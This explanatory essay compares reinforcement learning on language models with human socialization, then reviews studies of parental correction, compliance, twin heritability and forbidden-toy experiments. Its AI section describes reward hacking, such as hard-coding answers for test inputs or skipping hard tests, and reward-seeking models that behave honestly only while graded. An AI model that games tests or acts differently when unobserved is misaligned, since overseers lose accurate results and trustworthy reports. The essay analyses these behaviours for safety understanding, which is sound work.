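# How Reinforcement Learning's Training Pressure Compares with Human Socialization

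## How a language model gets its character, and what later training might do to it

Socialization is the process by which people take on the values and habits of their families and societies. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. AI developers use reinforcement learning on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also try to give these models a character, with traits such as honesty and a reluctance to do harm.

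Human socialization is a little like reinforcement learning. Parents praise and scold, schools grade, and employers pay, yet most people still end up with some values that they act on when nobody is watching. Whether a model's character can similarly survive reinforcement learning is an open question, and much of the disagreement is about how much pressure each process applies.

### Pretraining, personas and character training

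A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token throughout a huge amount of books, news, code and forum conversations. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This produces a base model, which nobody has yet tried to teach any particular values.

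To predict text well, a model needs some understanding of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. A model can't continue that story sensibly without keeping track of what Linda believes and what David wants. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate in this way. Some personas correspond to real people and others to fictional characters, including robots and computers.

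A base model can already act as a crude assistant if the developer lays out the text as a conversation between a user and somebody named "Assistant". The model then predicts what the Assistant would write next. The training that follows, called post-training, adjusts the model's weights to make the Assistant's replies more useful and less harmful.

Part of post-training is meant to shape a model's character. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training as the process that teaches language models their personality. Developers often start from a written constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants Claude to have and acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match them.

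Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, carried out character training on a small scale. They took gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote constitutions around five rules. Three of the rules were to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America, which were easy to measure because the model did not have them beforehand. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the rules. Next they had it answer questions with the constitution in its context, kept the answers that fit the constitution, and trained the model to give those answers without it. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer against the constitution.

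### One coding task, from attempt to update

Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores the result of an attempt, such as whether a program works. Suppose the task is to repair a function that should return the median of a list of numbers but crashes on some lists. The grader (whatever assigns the score) is a set of tests, and an attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In each attempt, the model reads the code, writes out some reasoning and edits the file. It makes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and two of them pass.

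Khursheed and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the others in its group. Here two of the eight attempts passed, so the average score is 0.25, and a passing attempt is 0.75 above the average while a failing one is 0.25 below it. The standard version divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly before the next task. It raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing attempts, with a strength proportional to 1.73, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six failing ones, with a strength proportional to 0.58.

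The credit goes to the whole attempt. Suppose one of the passing attempts repaired the function, while the other left it broken and added lines that check for the test inputs and return the expected answers. Both score 1 and get +1.73, so the update reinforces both the repair and the trick. If the model later uses the trick in all eight attempts, every score equals the average, the differences are zero, and this task no longer pushes the model in any direction, including back toward repairing the function.

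OpenAI reports in the system card, the safety document released with its o3 and o4-mini models, that it trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Character training can also use reinforcement learning, as it did in the small experiment with the constitution judge. Unlike the tests, which check only whether the code passes, the judge assesses whether an answer fits a character.

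### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters that pretraining taught. On their account, the base model holds a spread of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, an input *x* with a reply *y*, then works as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and hypotheses that predict something else lose it. This is close to Bayes' rule:

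P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona)

*The persona selection model* formally describes post-training as still leaving a distribution over possible Assistants, so the conversation can shift which one appears. The formula is an idealization. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that post-training only updates this distribution, and they allow that models also learn new skills during it.

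Marks and colleagues cite some odd results in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behavior elsewhere. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the US had 38 states. Training on insecure code made models express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts had asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act.

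One critic, commenting under *The persona selection model*, doubted that these results support the theory, because its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If training on insecure code had left models well behaved, they could have said that most people who write such code are careless and mean no harm. A co-author replied that the code examples looked malicious and pointed to the bird names, which the critic conceded were harder to explain away. The theory does seem to rule some things out, though fewer than a list of its successes suggests. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether personas account for all of a model's goal-directed behavior.

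### The comparison with upbringing

If post-training picks one character out of many, it resembles how anthropologists have long described growing up. *Remembering Clifford Geertz* (2006) quotes Geertz as writing that people begin with the equipment to live a thousand kinds of life and end up having lived one. A newborn could grow up to be a monk or a cattle herder, speaking any language, and the surrounding culture narrows the possibilities. In this comparison, pretraining provides the many possible characters and post-training narrows them down.

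People who build AI have long found the comparison attractive. Alan Turing suggested building a child-like program and educating it, and *Formal Raising* (2026) notes that he considered reward and punishment only part of that education. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), by Aydin and colleagues, proposes raising a model much like a child, with values present from early in training. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens Claude's constitution to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until adulthood. He also says that training a model to live up to the constitution is like a child forming an identity by imitating the heroes of books.

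Most people who learn as children not to steal do not unlearn it when they take a job that pays by results. It would be reassuring if the comparison held for language models, because a model with a well-chosen character might then learn to write excellent code to pass tests without its character changing.

One reason for doubt is that a language model is a different kind of learner from a child. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that children respond to kindness and lectures as they do because of how human brains work, and that a system with a different architecture and origin would respond differently. A defender of the persona selection model can reply that pretraining has already taught the model human ways of responding. The page counters that an AI that imitates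 a drunk person does not become drunk. The disagreement is over whether a simulated character, once training has settled on it, is enough to govern what the system does.

The most important objection here concerns pressure, and it would apply even if the learner were quite human-like. Cultural pressure is weak, because parents see only a fraction of what a child does and respond to only a fraction of that. It is also noisy, because a grandmother may reward what a teacher punishes, and the same joke may get a laugh one day and a scolding the next. And it runs both ways, since children argue, sulk, ask for reasons and change their parents' minds. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has little of this, because the grader scores every attempt, usually by the same standard, and reduces each one to a number that the model cannot dispute.

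A strong, consistent training process is good at finding loopholes and reinforcing them, which a weak, inconsistent one rarely does. A child who gets out of trouble by lying has succeeded once, and the next lie may fail. A model that stumbles on the trick with the test inputs is rewarded every time it works, across a great many attempts, until the trick becomes a habit.

The contrast is partly one of degree. *Personality Basins*, an essay on human personality, describes people, too, as becoming who they are by trying many things and doing more of what worked. Reinforcement learning is also noisy, because tests have gaps and judging models make mistakes. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point, but childhood has no equivalent, so "harder" pressure is difficult to define. Less pressure is not always better. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting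 AGI desires* associates heavy shaping of an AI's desires with the exploitation of loopholes, but it also lists dangers of light shaping, including that the outcome depends too much on the accidents of early learning.

A commenter on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post, proposes a mechanism behind the objection. Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing by people of ordinary and high ability, but none by anyone far beyond the human range. When reinforcement learning favors reasoning better than anything in that text, it may strengthen new machinery at the expense of the parts that simulate people. The character would then have less and less influence on what the model does. This is a conjecture about the network's internals, and the commenter acknowledges that Claude has so far kept a somewhat similar persona through such training.

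### Erosion, persistence and reward-seeking

If a developer gives a model an honest, careful character and then trains it heavily on outcomes, the character may erode. AI 2027, a fictional forecast that a commenter quoted under the persona selection post, describes two ways this could happen. The model may keep the word "honest" but narrow its meaning until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Or helpfulness may come to outweigh honesty, so that the model lies when a task requires it. In both cases, the character gradually changes into one that interferes less with getting results.

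The character may also persist. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion predicted that the motives and quirks from post-training will mostly survive, because training on tasks mainly adds skill, which the model still learns to use for whatever goal the user sets. Developers can also alternate the two kinds of training to pull the model back toward its character. Persistence is good only if the character was good to begin with, since a persona that had merely learned to sound virtuous would persist too.

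Training may instead favor a model that pursues reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behavior that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The model may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The counterpart in upbringing, which AI 2027 also mentions, is a teenager who has learned to smile and nod through lectures on morality, and whose opinions further lectures barely change.

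A model might show a mix of these outcomes, such as staying scrupulous in conversation but cutting corners in code. Khursheed and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say it is unclear whether the good behavior a model learns in character training survives further reinforcement learning.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, though the two are easily confused. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* introduces the subject with a well-known case, a program in a boat-racing game that collected points and never finished its laps. Researchers also apply the term to cheating on evaluations, where no reward is at stake. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes a note from METR, an organization that tests AI models, which explains that such cheating is evidence of what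 the model learned in training.

Reward hacking and reward seeking can each occur without the other. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that always adds the marker pytest.mark.skip to difficult tests, which makes the testing software skip them, so their failures never show up. That is reward hacking, but the model may do it out of narrow habit, without considering a grader. Another model might promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and keep the promise only because it infers that the grader is scoring honesty. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, since it behaves exactly as the developer wanted. But if it came to believe that the grader scored only task completion, it would use the tool. While it is being graded, a model like this can look the same as one whose honest character has survived training.

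## Observational studies of how families and cultures shape people

Researchers can partly test whether human socialization is weak, noisy and two-way by counting interactions. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have recorded in family homes how often parents correct small children and what the children do next. Anthropologists have kept similar records of whole communities. These records show that influence runs in both directions, but they give less support to the idea that the pressure is weak.

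### How often parents correct a toddler

Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, followed 26 families in the western United States. An observer filmed each family for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most again at 19 and 24 months. The observer logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticized what the child had done. Over 72 visits, mothers stepped in 1,861 times over harm, danger or inconvenience, or 10.3 times an hour. At ten waking hours a day, that rate would come to about 37,000 corrections a year.

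Earlier studies give a similar impression. In *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old* (1971), Minton, Kagan and Levine watched 90 children at home with their mothers. They mostly recorded mothers forbidding mild misdeeds, and the children generally obeyed. In *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey counted all the commands 15 mothers gave to children just over a year old and found about one every two minutes. Many of those commands told the child to do something rather than to stop, so the figure is not a rate of correction.

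The hourly rate in Dahl's study may be higher than on an ordinary afternoon, because every visit included a mealtime and an older sibling. Parents also behave differently in front of a stranger. *A cautionary note*, a study of 36 families with toddlers, found that parents interacted less with the child in the first two sessions than in later ones, and were more negative when they did interact. Dahl's observers came only once at each age, so families may not have had time to relax around them.

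Even if the true rate were half as high, correction would not be rare at this age. But most of it has little to do with values. In Dahl's families, 56% of the interventions were about inconvenience, such as spilled food, and 38% were about danger to the child. Only 120 of the 1,861, or 6%, were about hitting, biting or otherwise hurting someone, a rate of two every three hours. These studies also stop at about age two, before children start spending much of the day out of their parents' sight.

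### How consistent the feedback is

Toddlers often ignore what they are told, and mothers do not always insist. In Dahl's study, toddlers complied at once in 59% of the situations where they had hurt somebody, 42% of those involving danger and 46% of those involving inconvenience. Mothers gave in or compromised in 10% of the situations involving inconvenience and 7% of those involving danger.

But they gave in only 2.5% of the time when the conflict was about hurting others. They also used more direct commands ("don't hit your brother") and fewer distractions than they did over a mess. So the feedback was most consistent on the most clearly moral rule.

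The observers logged a situation only if the mother reacted, so the study cannot show how many misdeeds she missed or let pass. That number is important for comparing mothers with a grader that scores every attempt.

Research on family conflict gives little support to the idea that inconsistent feedback protects children's values. *Inconsistent parenting* (1989) compared mothers of preschoolers with conduct problems to mothers of other preschoolers, observing at home whether each mother followed through on her demands. Mothers of the children with conduct problems were inconsistent in a larger share of conflicts, and inconsistency was associated with more family conflict overall.

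Maccoby (1992), in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children*, describes therapists who worked with the families of aggressive boys. In some families, the boys' behavior improved after the parents replaced capricious control with firm rules. This is somewhat better evidence than a comparison of families, because the behavior changed after the parenting did. Still, noise in parents' responses may have different effects at different levels, so findings from homes where demands mean nothing may not apply to typical homes where parents sometimes miss things.

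### Children's effects on parents

In a 1968 article in *Psychological Review*, the psychologist Richard Bell argued that a correlation between how parents behave and how their children behave does not show who is influencing whom. Researchers had long assumed that the influence ran from parent to child, so when harsh parents had aggressive children, they concluded that harshness caused aggression. Bell pointed out that the same correlation would appear if aggressive children provoked their parents into harshness. He proposed that children differ from birth in ways that affect how their parents treat them, and he showed that much of the existing literature could plausibly be read this way. He did not prove that children have the larger influence.

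Maccoby describes how the field changed in the decades around Bell's article. Behaviorists had seen parents as trainers who strengthened good behavior with rewards and removed bad behavior with punishments, much as reinforcement learning does. Several findings counted against this view. A study of nearly 400 families found few links between child-rearing practices and children's personalities. Children learned grammar with little help from parental reward. When parents responded promptly to crying, which on this view should have reinforced it, their babies came to cry less and explore more.

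Researchers then began to film parents and babies and code the recordings moment by moment. According to Maccoby, several of these analyses found that the baby's behavior drove the interaction more than the parent's did. Babies whose mothers answered their smiles learned to take turns, waiting for the mother to respond before acting again, rather than just smiling more often.

Parents and children can also influence each other in harmful ways. In the homes of aggressive boys, parent and child fell into long exchanges of threats and defiance, which researchers call coercive cycles. These parents rewarded aggression no more than other parents did, but their punishments were less effective. The *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on early conduct problems, reports extensive later support for the idea that such cycles contribute to antisocial behavior.

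The balance of influence also changes with age. *Maternal Emotion Coaching and Child Emotion Regulation* tracked the order of behaviors as mothers and children interacted. At age three, a mother's encouragement of positive emotions made her child more likely to comply, and compliance made her more likely to encourage. At age four, influence ran mainly from parent to child. Toddlers in Dahl's families also learned to argue, protesting verbally in 1% of situations at 14 months and in 12% at 24 months.

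Parents still have more control than their children. They choose where a child goes and whom the child meets, and they can carry the child away from an argument. But a child can change what its parents ask for, whereas a model cannot change what a test suite requires.

### Complying and meaning it

A child who puts the toys away may have accepted the rule or may only be responding to the parent standing there. *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) calls the first committed compliance, in which the child embraces the mother's request and carries it out eagerly, without constant reminders. In the second, situational compliance, the child cooperates half-heartedly and stops when the mother's attention moves elsewhere.

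Researchers studied 108 children in Iowa at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months, in a laboratory furnished partly as a living room. In one task, the mother asked the child to tidy up a large number of toys. In the other, she told the child not to touch a shelf of especially attractive toys. Coders watched the recordings in 30-second segments and noted the child's main behavior in each. For the shelf task, they counted only the segments that followed the child showing interest in the shelf.

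| Share of segments | 14 months | 22 months | 33 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying up: committed | 14% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Tidying up: situational | 14% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Leaving the shelf alone: committed | 40% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Leaving the shelf alone: situational | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |

Children found it much easier to hold back from something pleasant than to keep doing something dull. Even at nearly four, they tidied up eagerly less than a third of the time.

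The researchers then tested internalization, which in psychology means coming to hold a norm as one's own and so following it without surveillance or reward. The mother repeated the rule about the shelf, gave the child a boring sorting task and went into the next room for eight minutes. During one of those minutes, a woman the child didn't know came in and played with the forbidden toys. At the two older ages, the researchers also left the child alone for five minutes to finish tidying up.

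Children who had shown more committed compliance followed the rules better when alone. Of 24 correlations between the two measures, 12 were statistically significant, ranging from 0.21 to 0.43, and another 6 were nearly significant. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlation with rule-following when alone, and two of its correlations were significantly negative. The link with committed compliance remained after Kochanska and colleagues controlled for how forcefully each mother used her power.

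A child who tidies up only because the mother is watching resembles a model that keeps its promise only because it predicts that a grader will score honesty. With the mother in the room, this child and one who would tidy up anyway both put toys in the basket, so sending her out helps to tell them apart.

The test was limited because the mother was behind a door and had repeated the rule minutes earlier, and because the children only had to leave the toys alone for eight minutes. The correlations do not show that committed compliance produces internalization, because committed compliance may just be an early sign of it. Children with more fearful temperaments did better at leaving the shelf alone but no better at tidying up, so some of what coders recorded as wholehearted acceptance of the rule may have been timidity. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis that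 pools the results of earlier studies, similarly warns that the intention behind a child's compliance can be hard to judge.

The children's commitment was also largely specific to the task. Those who willingly left the shelf alone were generally no more willing than others to tidy up, and commitment in one task mostly predicted how children behaved when alone in that same task. Cooperation with the mother correlated only modestly (0.23) with cooperation with the experimenter. These results give little support to the idea that a child who accepts one rule thereby acquires a generally good character, at least before the age of four.

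Kochanska's later research focuses more on the parent-child relationship than on individual requests. It examines mutually responsive orientation, a pattern in which parent and child are attentive to each other and cooperate readily. *Early relational origins of Theory of Mind* describes how researchers measure it. They observe a parent and a three-year-old for 25 minutes of ordinary activities, such as having a snack or waiting while the parent is busy, and rate the parent's responsiveness from 1 to 7. They rate the child's responsiveness to the parent separately.

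The *Annual Research Review* describes a study by Kochanska and others in which a more mutually responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer later conduct problems among young children with many callous and unemotional traits, but not among those with few. So the relationship seems to matter more for some children, in this case the ones who might be expected to be hardest to reach.

### Perceiving a message and accepting it

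*Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (Grusec and Goodnow, 1994) describes two steps by which discipline leads a child to internalize a value. The child has to perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it.

A child may misunderstand a parent's message or reject it. If a father shouts at his son for hitting his sister, the boy may conclude that the offense was making her scream. Or he may understand that his father objects to hitting but decide that his father is being unfair, since she hit him first. On this account, a child is more likely to accept a message if the parent's reaction seems appropriate, if the child wants to go along with the parent, and if the value feels like the child's own idea. A harsher punishment may get the boy's attention but also make him feel wronged.

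Evidence that Maccoby reviews fits this account fairly well. Forceful methods often got immediate obedience, but children were more likely to behave well out of their parents' sight if their parents had pointed out how their actions affected other people and had credited them with good motives. The mothers in Dahl's study gave a reason in 41% of all situations. When they explained why a child should not have hurt someone, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63% of the time.

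A commentary, *Beyond Cognition* (1994), objected that the theory relies heavily on how children process information and therefore seems best suited to middle childhood and adolescence. It suggested studying younger children's emotional reactions to wrongdoing and how they read other people's faces. *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future*, a reply from Grusec and Goodnow's side, said that the theory gives emotion as much weight as thought and certainly applies to preschoolers. The theory is hard to test because researchers cannot observe acceptance directly and must infer it from what the child later says or does.

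The acceptance step has no clear equivalent in outcome-based reinforcement learning. A model might write in its reasoning that a test is unfair, but the update does not require its agreement.

### What twin studies attribute to the family

If parents correct toddlers thousands of times, one might expect children who grow up in the same home to become alike. Twin studies test this by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins on a trait are:

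r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Here A is the share of the variation between people that comes from genes, and C is the share that comes from the environment twins share, including their parents. If identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.4, then A is 0.4 and C is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error.

*Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman et al., 2015) pooled results for 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications. On average, genes accounted for 49% of the variation and shared environment for 17%. The traits include physical and medical ones as well as behavior, so 17% is not an estimate for moral values in particular. Still, it is lower than one would expect if parents could mold their children as they please.

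In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, Harris (2000) argued from evidence of this kind that parents, teachers and peers each influence how a child behaves in their own domain. The Iowa children's cooperation carried over only slightly from their mothers to another adult, which is consistent with this claim. Harris also argued that the data were compatible with parents having no long-term effect at all, but this does not show that they have none.

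Twin studies also reveal little about the influence of a whole culture, because they measure what causes differences between people, and a culture can make people alike. Nearly all twins raised in Denmark speak Danish, so a twin study there would find almost no variation in native language for upbringing to explain, even though upbringing is the only reason they speak Danish rather than Thai. Similarly, if almost every family in a country teaches its children not to steal, that teaching could have a large effect and contribute almost nothing to C.

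The twin-study model also counts some effects of parents as unshared experience, such as those of a mother treating her twins differently. It can count others as genetic, such as the consequences when a child's inherited temper provokes harsh treatment, as Bell suggested. Twin studies do suggest that ordinary differences between families in one society have modest effects on many traits. But the question about reinforcement learning is how far training moves an AI model from where it started, so the closest human comparison would be with a child who had grown up with no culture at all.

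In *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology* (1961), the sociologist Dennis Wrong accused his colleagues of picturing people as absorbing their society's norms completely and wanting approval above all else. His essay, which was theoretical and presented no new data, pointed out that people also have bodily drives and interests that bring them into conflict with those norms. He argued that internalizing a norm does not guarantee obeying it, since a person can hold a norm sincerely, break it and feel guilty. If even people with consciences are never fully socialized, then a model that sometimes breaks its own rules is not necessarily less well socialized than a person.

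### When socialization is harsh

The best records of socialization among adults come from small communities, where people can watch one another closely. Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analyzed 308 conversations she had noted down in Botswana in 1974 and in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. In the 1970s, the Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering and shared food widely. People criticized somebody's behavior in 56% of the conversations and praised somebody's behavior in only 7%. Just one case of praise was for generosity. Wiessner explains that thanking people for sharing would imply a debt, which would threaten the equality the Ju/'hoansi value.

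She sorted the criticism into four grades: mockery, mild complaint, harsh complaint and criticism accompanied by violence. People who complained harshly were unlikely to share food with the offender until they had calmed down. In one case, men tired of another man's boasting began by joking about it, moved on to harsh criticism over several days and finally refused him meat. He left the camp for some weeks. Another man in a similar position slaughtered one of his few cows and shared it out. When groups criticized someone, about seven adults took part on average, and children were always present.

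A person who depended on the camp for food could hardly ignore this pressure. According to Peaceful Societies, a university website that summarizes Wiessner's study, only about 3% of group punishments ended in violent brawls. People who punished others risked losing a useful neighbor or starting a fight, which gave them a reason for restraint that an automated grader does not have.

The percentages do not come from a random sample of conversations. Wiessner concentrated on groups of more than three people, and a single offense could set off several conversations. Her notes show that criticism was a regular part of life in these camps, but not what share of offenses drew a response.

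Heavy criticism did not necessarily change people, either. In a later paper, *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (2020), Wiessner reports that gossip sessions among the Ju/'hoansi had only a limited effect on behavior. She suggests this may be because competition and jealousy prompted about 30% of the gossip. People who suspect that their critics are jealous have a reason to reject the criticism, as Grusec and Goodnow's theory would predict.

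The same paper describes the Enga, farmers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. They used to raise children with harsh corporal punishment, and families sometimes cut the hamstrings of dangerous repeat offenders to restrict their movement. But in 333 village court cases observed between 2008 and 2019, people not directly harmed rarely punished the offender. The courts heard both sides and usually arranged compensation, which neighbors often helped the offender pay. Because a society can be harsh with its children and conciliatory with its adults, a single adjective can't adequately describe how strongly a culture presses on people.

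Physical punishment is also common in places where people think of themselves as gentle. George Holden, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, had parents in 33 families wear audio recorders at home for four to six evenings. SMU's *Real-time audio of corporal punishment shows kids misbehave within 10 minutes* reports that the recordings captured 41 incidents of hitting or spanking. Most followed minor disobedience, such as sucking fingers or getting out of a chair. On average, parents struck the child less than half a minute after first attempting discipline. In 30 of the 41 incidents, the child misbehaved again within ten minutes.

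Holden put the rate of hitting at 18 times a week, compared with the 18 times a year that American parents of two-year-olds typically report. The weekly figure is hard to get from 41 incidents in 33 families over about five evenings each, unless Holden assumed that parents hit at a similar rate during the rest of the day. The selection of families may also have raised the figure. According to Time, the researchers turned away volunteers who said they never yelled at home, although Holden said there were few of these. Even so, the recordings are good evidence that some parents hit their children more often than parents admit in surveys.

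They are weaker evidence that spanking fails. The study had no comparison showing how soon the same children would have misbehaved after a calm explanation. The mothers in Dahl's study, whose children were younger, stepped in about every six minutes, so small children may misbehave again within ten minutes after any kind of discipline.

The longer-term dispute is whether physical punishment makes children more aggressive or aggressive children get more punishment. Researchers who favor the first explanation can point out that hitting gives a child an example of violence to copy and no reason to accept the rule. Their critics can reply with Bell's argument, and can add that children also inherit genes from the parents who hit them. Holden and his co-authors note that mothers who report spanking are also more likely to report physical abuse, so studies that fail to separate the two may attribute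 the effects of abuse to spanking.

Following children over time helps because researchers can compare children who behaved equally badly at the start. But two children with the same questionnaire score may still differ in ways that their parents can see and the researchers cannot. Better measurement can help a little. Rothbaum and Weisz (1994), in *Parental Caregiving and Child Externalizing Behavior in Nonclinical Samples*, pooled 47 studies and found stronger links between parenting and disruptive behavior when researchers observed or interviewed parents than when they relied on questionnaires. A stronger correlation still does not show whether parents are influencing their children or the reverse. Researchers cannot ethically assign children at random to years of beatings, though psychologists have varied milder threats and rewards.

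## Experiments on people under weak and strong pressure

Because experimenters can assign people to weak or strong pressure, they don't have to guess whether harsh parents made a child difficult or a difficult child made the parents harsh. In the most useful experiments, they then remove the pressure and watch what people do, much as the Iowa researchers did when they sent the mother out of the room.

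### The forbidden toy

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) studied 22 children, about four years old, at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well had each child rank five toys by choosing between pairs. He put the child's second favorite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe version, he said that if the child disobeyed he would be very angry, would take all his toys and never come back, and would think the child was a baby. Each child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half had the mild version first.

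The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror. No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it. The experimenter then came back and had each child rank the toys again.

| Change in the toy's rank | Fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 of them) | 0 | 4 | 7 |

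The severe threat probably had little effect on how much the children liked the toy, while the mild threat made some of them like it less. The toy rose about as often under the severe threat as it did when the experimenter took it with him (bottom row). In the latter case, perhaps it rose because he had drawn attention to it or because the children got bored with the others.

Aronson and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. A child who wants a toy but leaves it alone needs a reason for doing so. A severe threat is reason enough, but a mild one is not, so the child can add another reason by deciding that the toy is not much fun.

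Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had already tested the idea with money. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and the experimenter then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were interesting. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who got $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith expressed the amount of dissonance as a ratio:

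dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did, and C is the total weight of the thoughts that support it. If the toy's appeal counts for 4, a mild threat for 1 and a severe threat for 12, the mild threat gives 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the severe one gives 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. Nobody can measure these weights, but the formula shows why the theory predicts the most change when pressure is barely sufficient. If the threat were weaker still, the child would play with the toy and have no need to justify avoiding it.

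OpenTextBC's *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* applies a rival explanation, self-perception, to the same experiment. In this account, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior, and discomfort plays no role. The child notices that they left the toy alone for no strong reason and concludes that it can't be very appealing.

### Whether the change lasts

Aronson and Carlsmith checked the rankings again at the start of the second session, 45 days after the first. Five of the 11 children who had begun with the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with two of the 11 who had begun with the severe threat. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

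In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman tested how the severity of a threat affected boys' later behavior. He told schoolboys that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot, threatened some mildly and others severely, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, a different experimenter let the boys who had obeyed play with whatever they liked. Most of those who had heard the severe threat now played with the robot, compared with about a third of those who had heard the mild one. The severity of the threat made little difference later in groups where Freedman had stayed in the room during the first session. With an adult watching, even a boy under mild threat had an obvious reason to obey.

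In *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973), Mark Lepper tested something closer to good character than a changed attitude toward one robot. About three weeks after second graders had obeyed a mild or severe threat about a toy, he gave them a game in which they could win prizes by falsifying their scores. Children who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one. If this result is reliable, it suggests that children who obey with little outside reason may come to see themselves as people who follow rules.

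Other experiments in the 1960s and 1970s, most of them small, also found that mild threats lowered the appeal of a forbidden toy more than severe ones did. Age seems to matter too. IntroPsych's *Psychological reactance* describes a 1974 experiment in which Allen and Allen forbade a toy without explanation. Preschoolers then liked the toy less, but fourth graders liked it more. So a gentle prohibition does not always lead to acceptance, and older children may want a reason for it.

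### Freedom to refuse

In dissonance research, the effect of an incentive's size can depend on whether people are free to refuse it. Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, offered students different amounts of money to argue for a position they disagreed with. When the students knew the payment and could still refuse, a smaller payment changed their attitudes more. When they learned about the payment only after committing themselves, a larger payment had more effect, as one would expect if the money reinforced what they had said.

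A language model cannot refuse the terms of reinforcement learning, so if its training resembles either condition, it resembles the one where larger rewards changed people more. The resemblance is loose, because the students still had to interpret the payment.

Free choice became a standard part of cognitive dissonance theory, as FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts, but the evidence for it has weakened. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. People who argued against their own view shifted toward what they had written more than people who wrote on a neutral subject. But the shift was about the same whether the experimenters gave them little choice or stressed that the essay was voluntary.

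This replication casts doubt on the theory behind the experiments with toys. If people's views shift toward what they have said regardless of how freely they said it, then the lack of an outside reason may not be what changes their views. The replication does not overturn the toy experiments themselves, because it used adults and essays and did not vary the severity of a threat.

### Rewards for drawing

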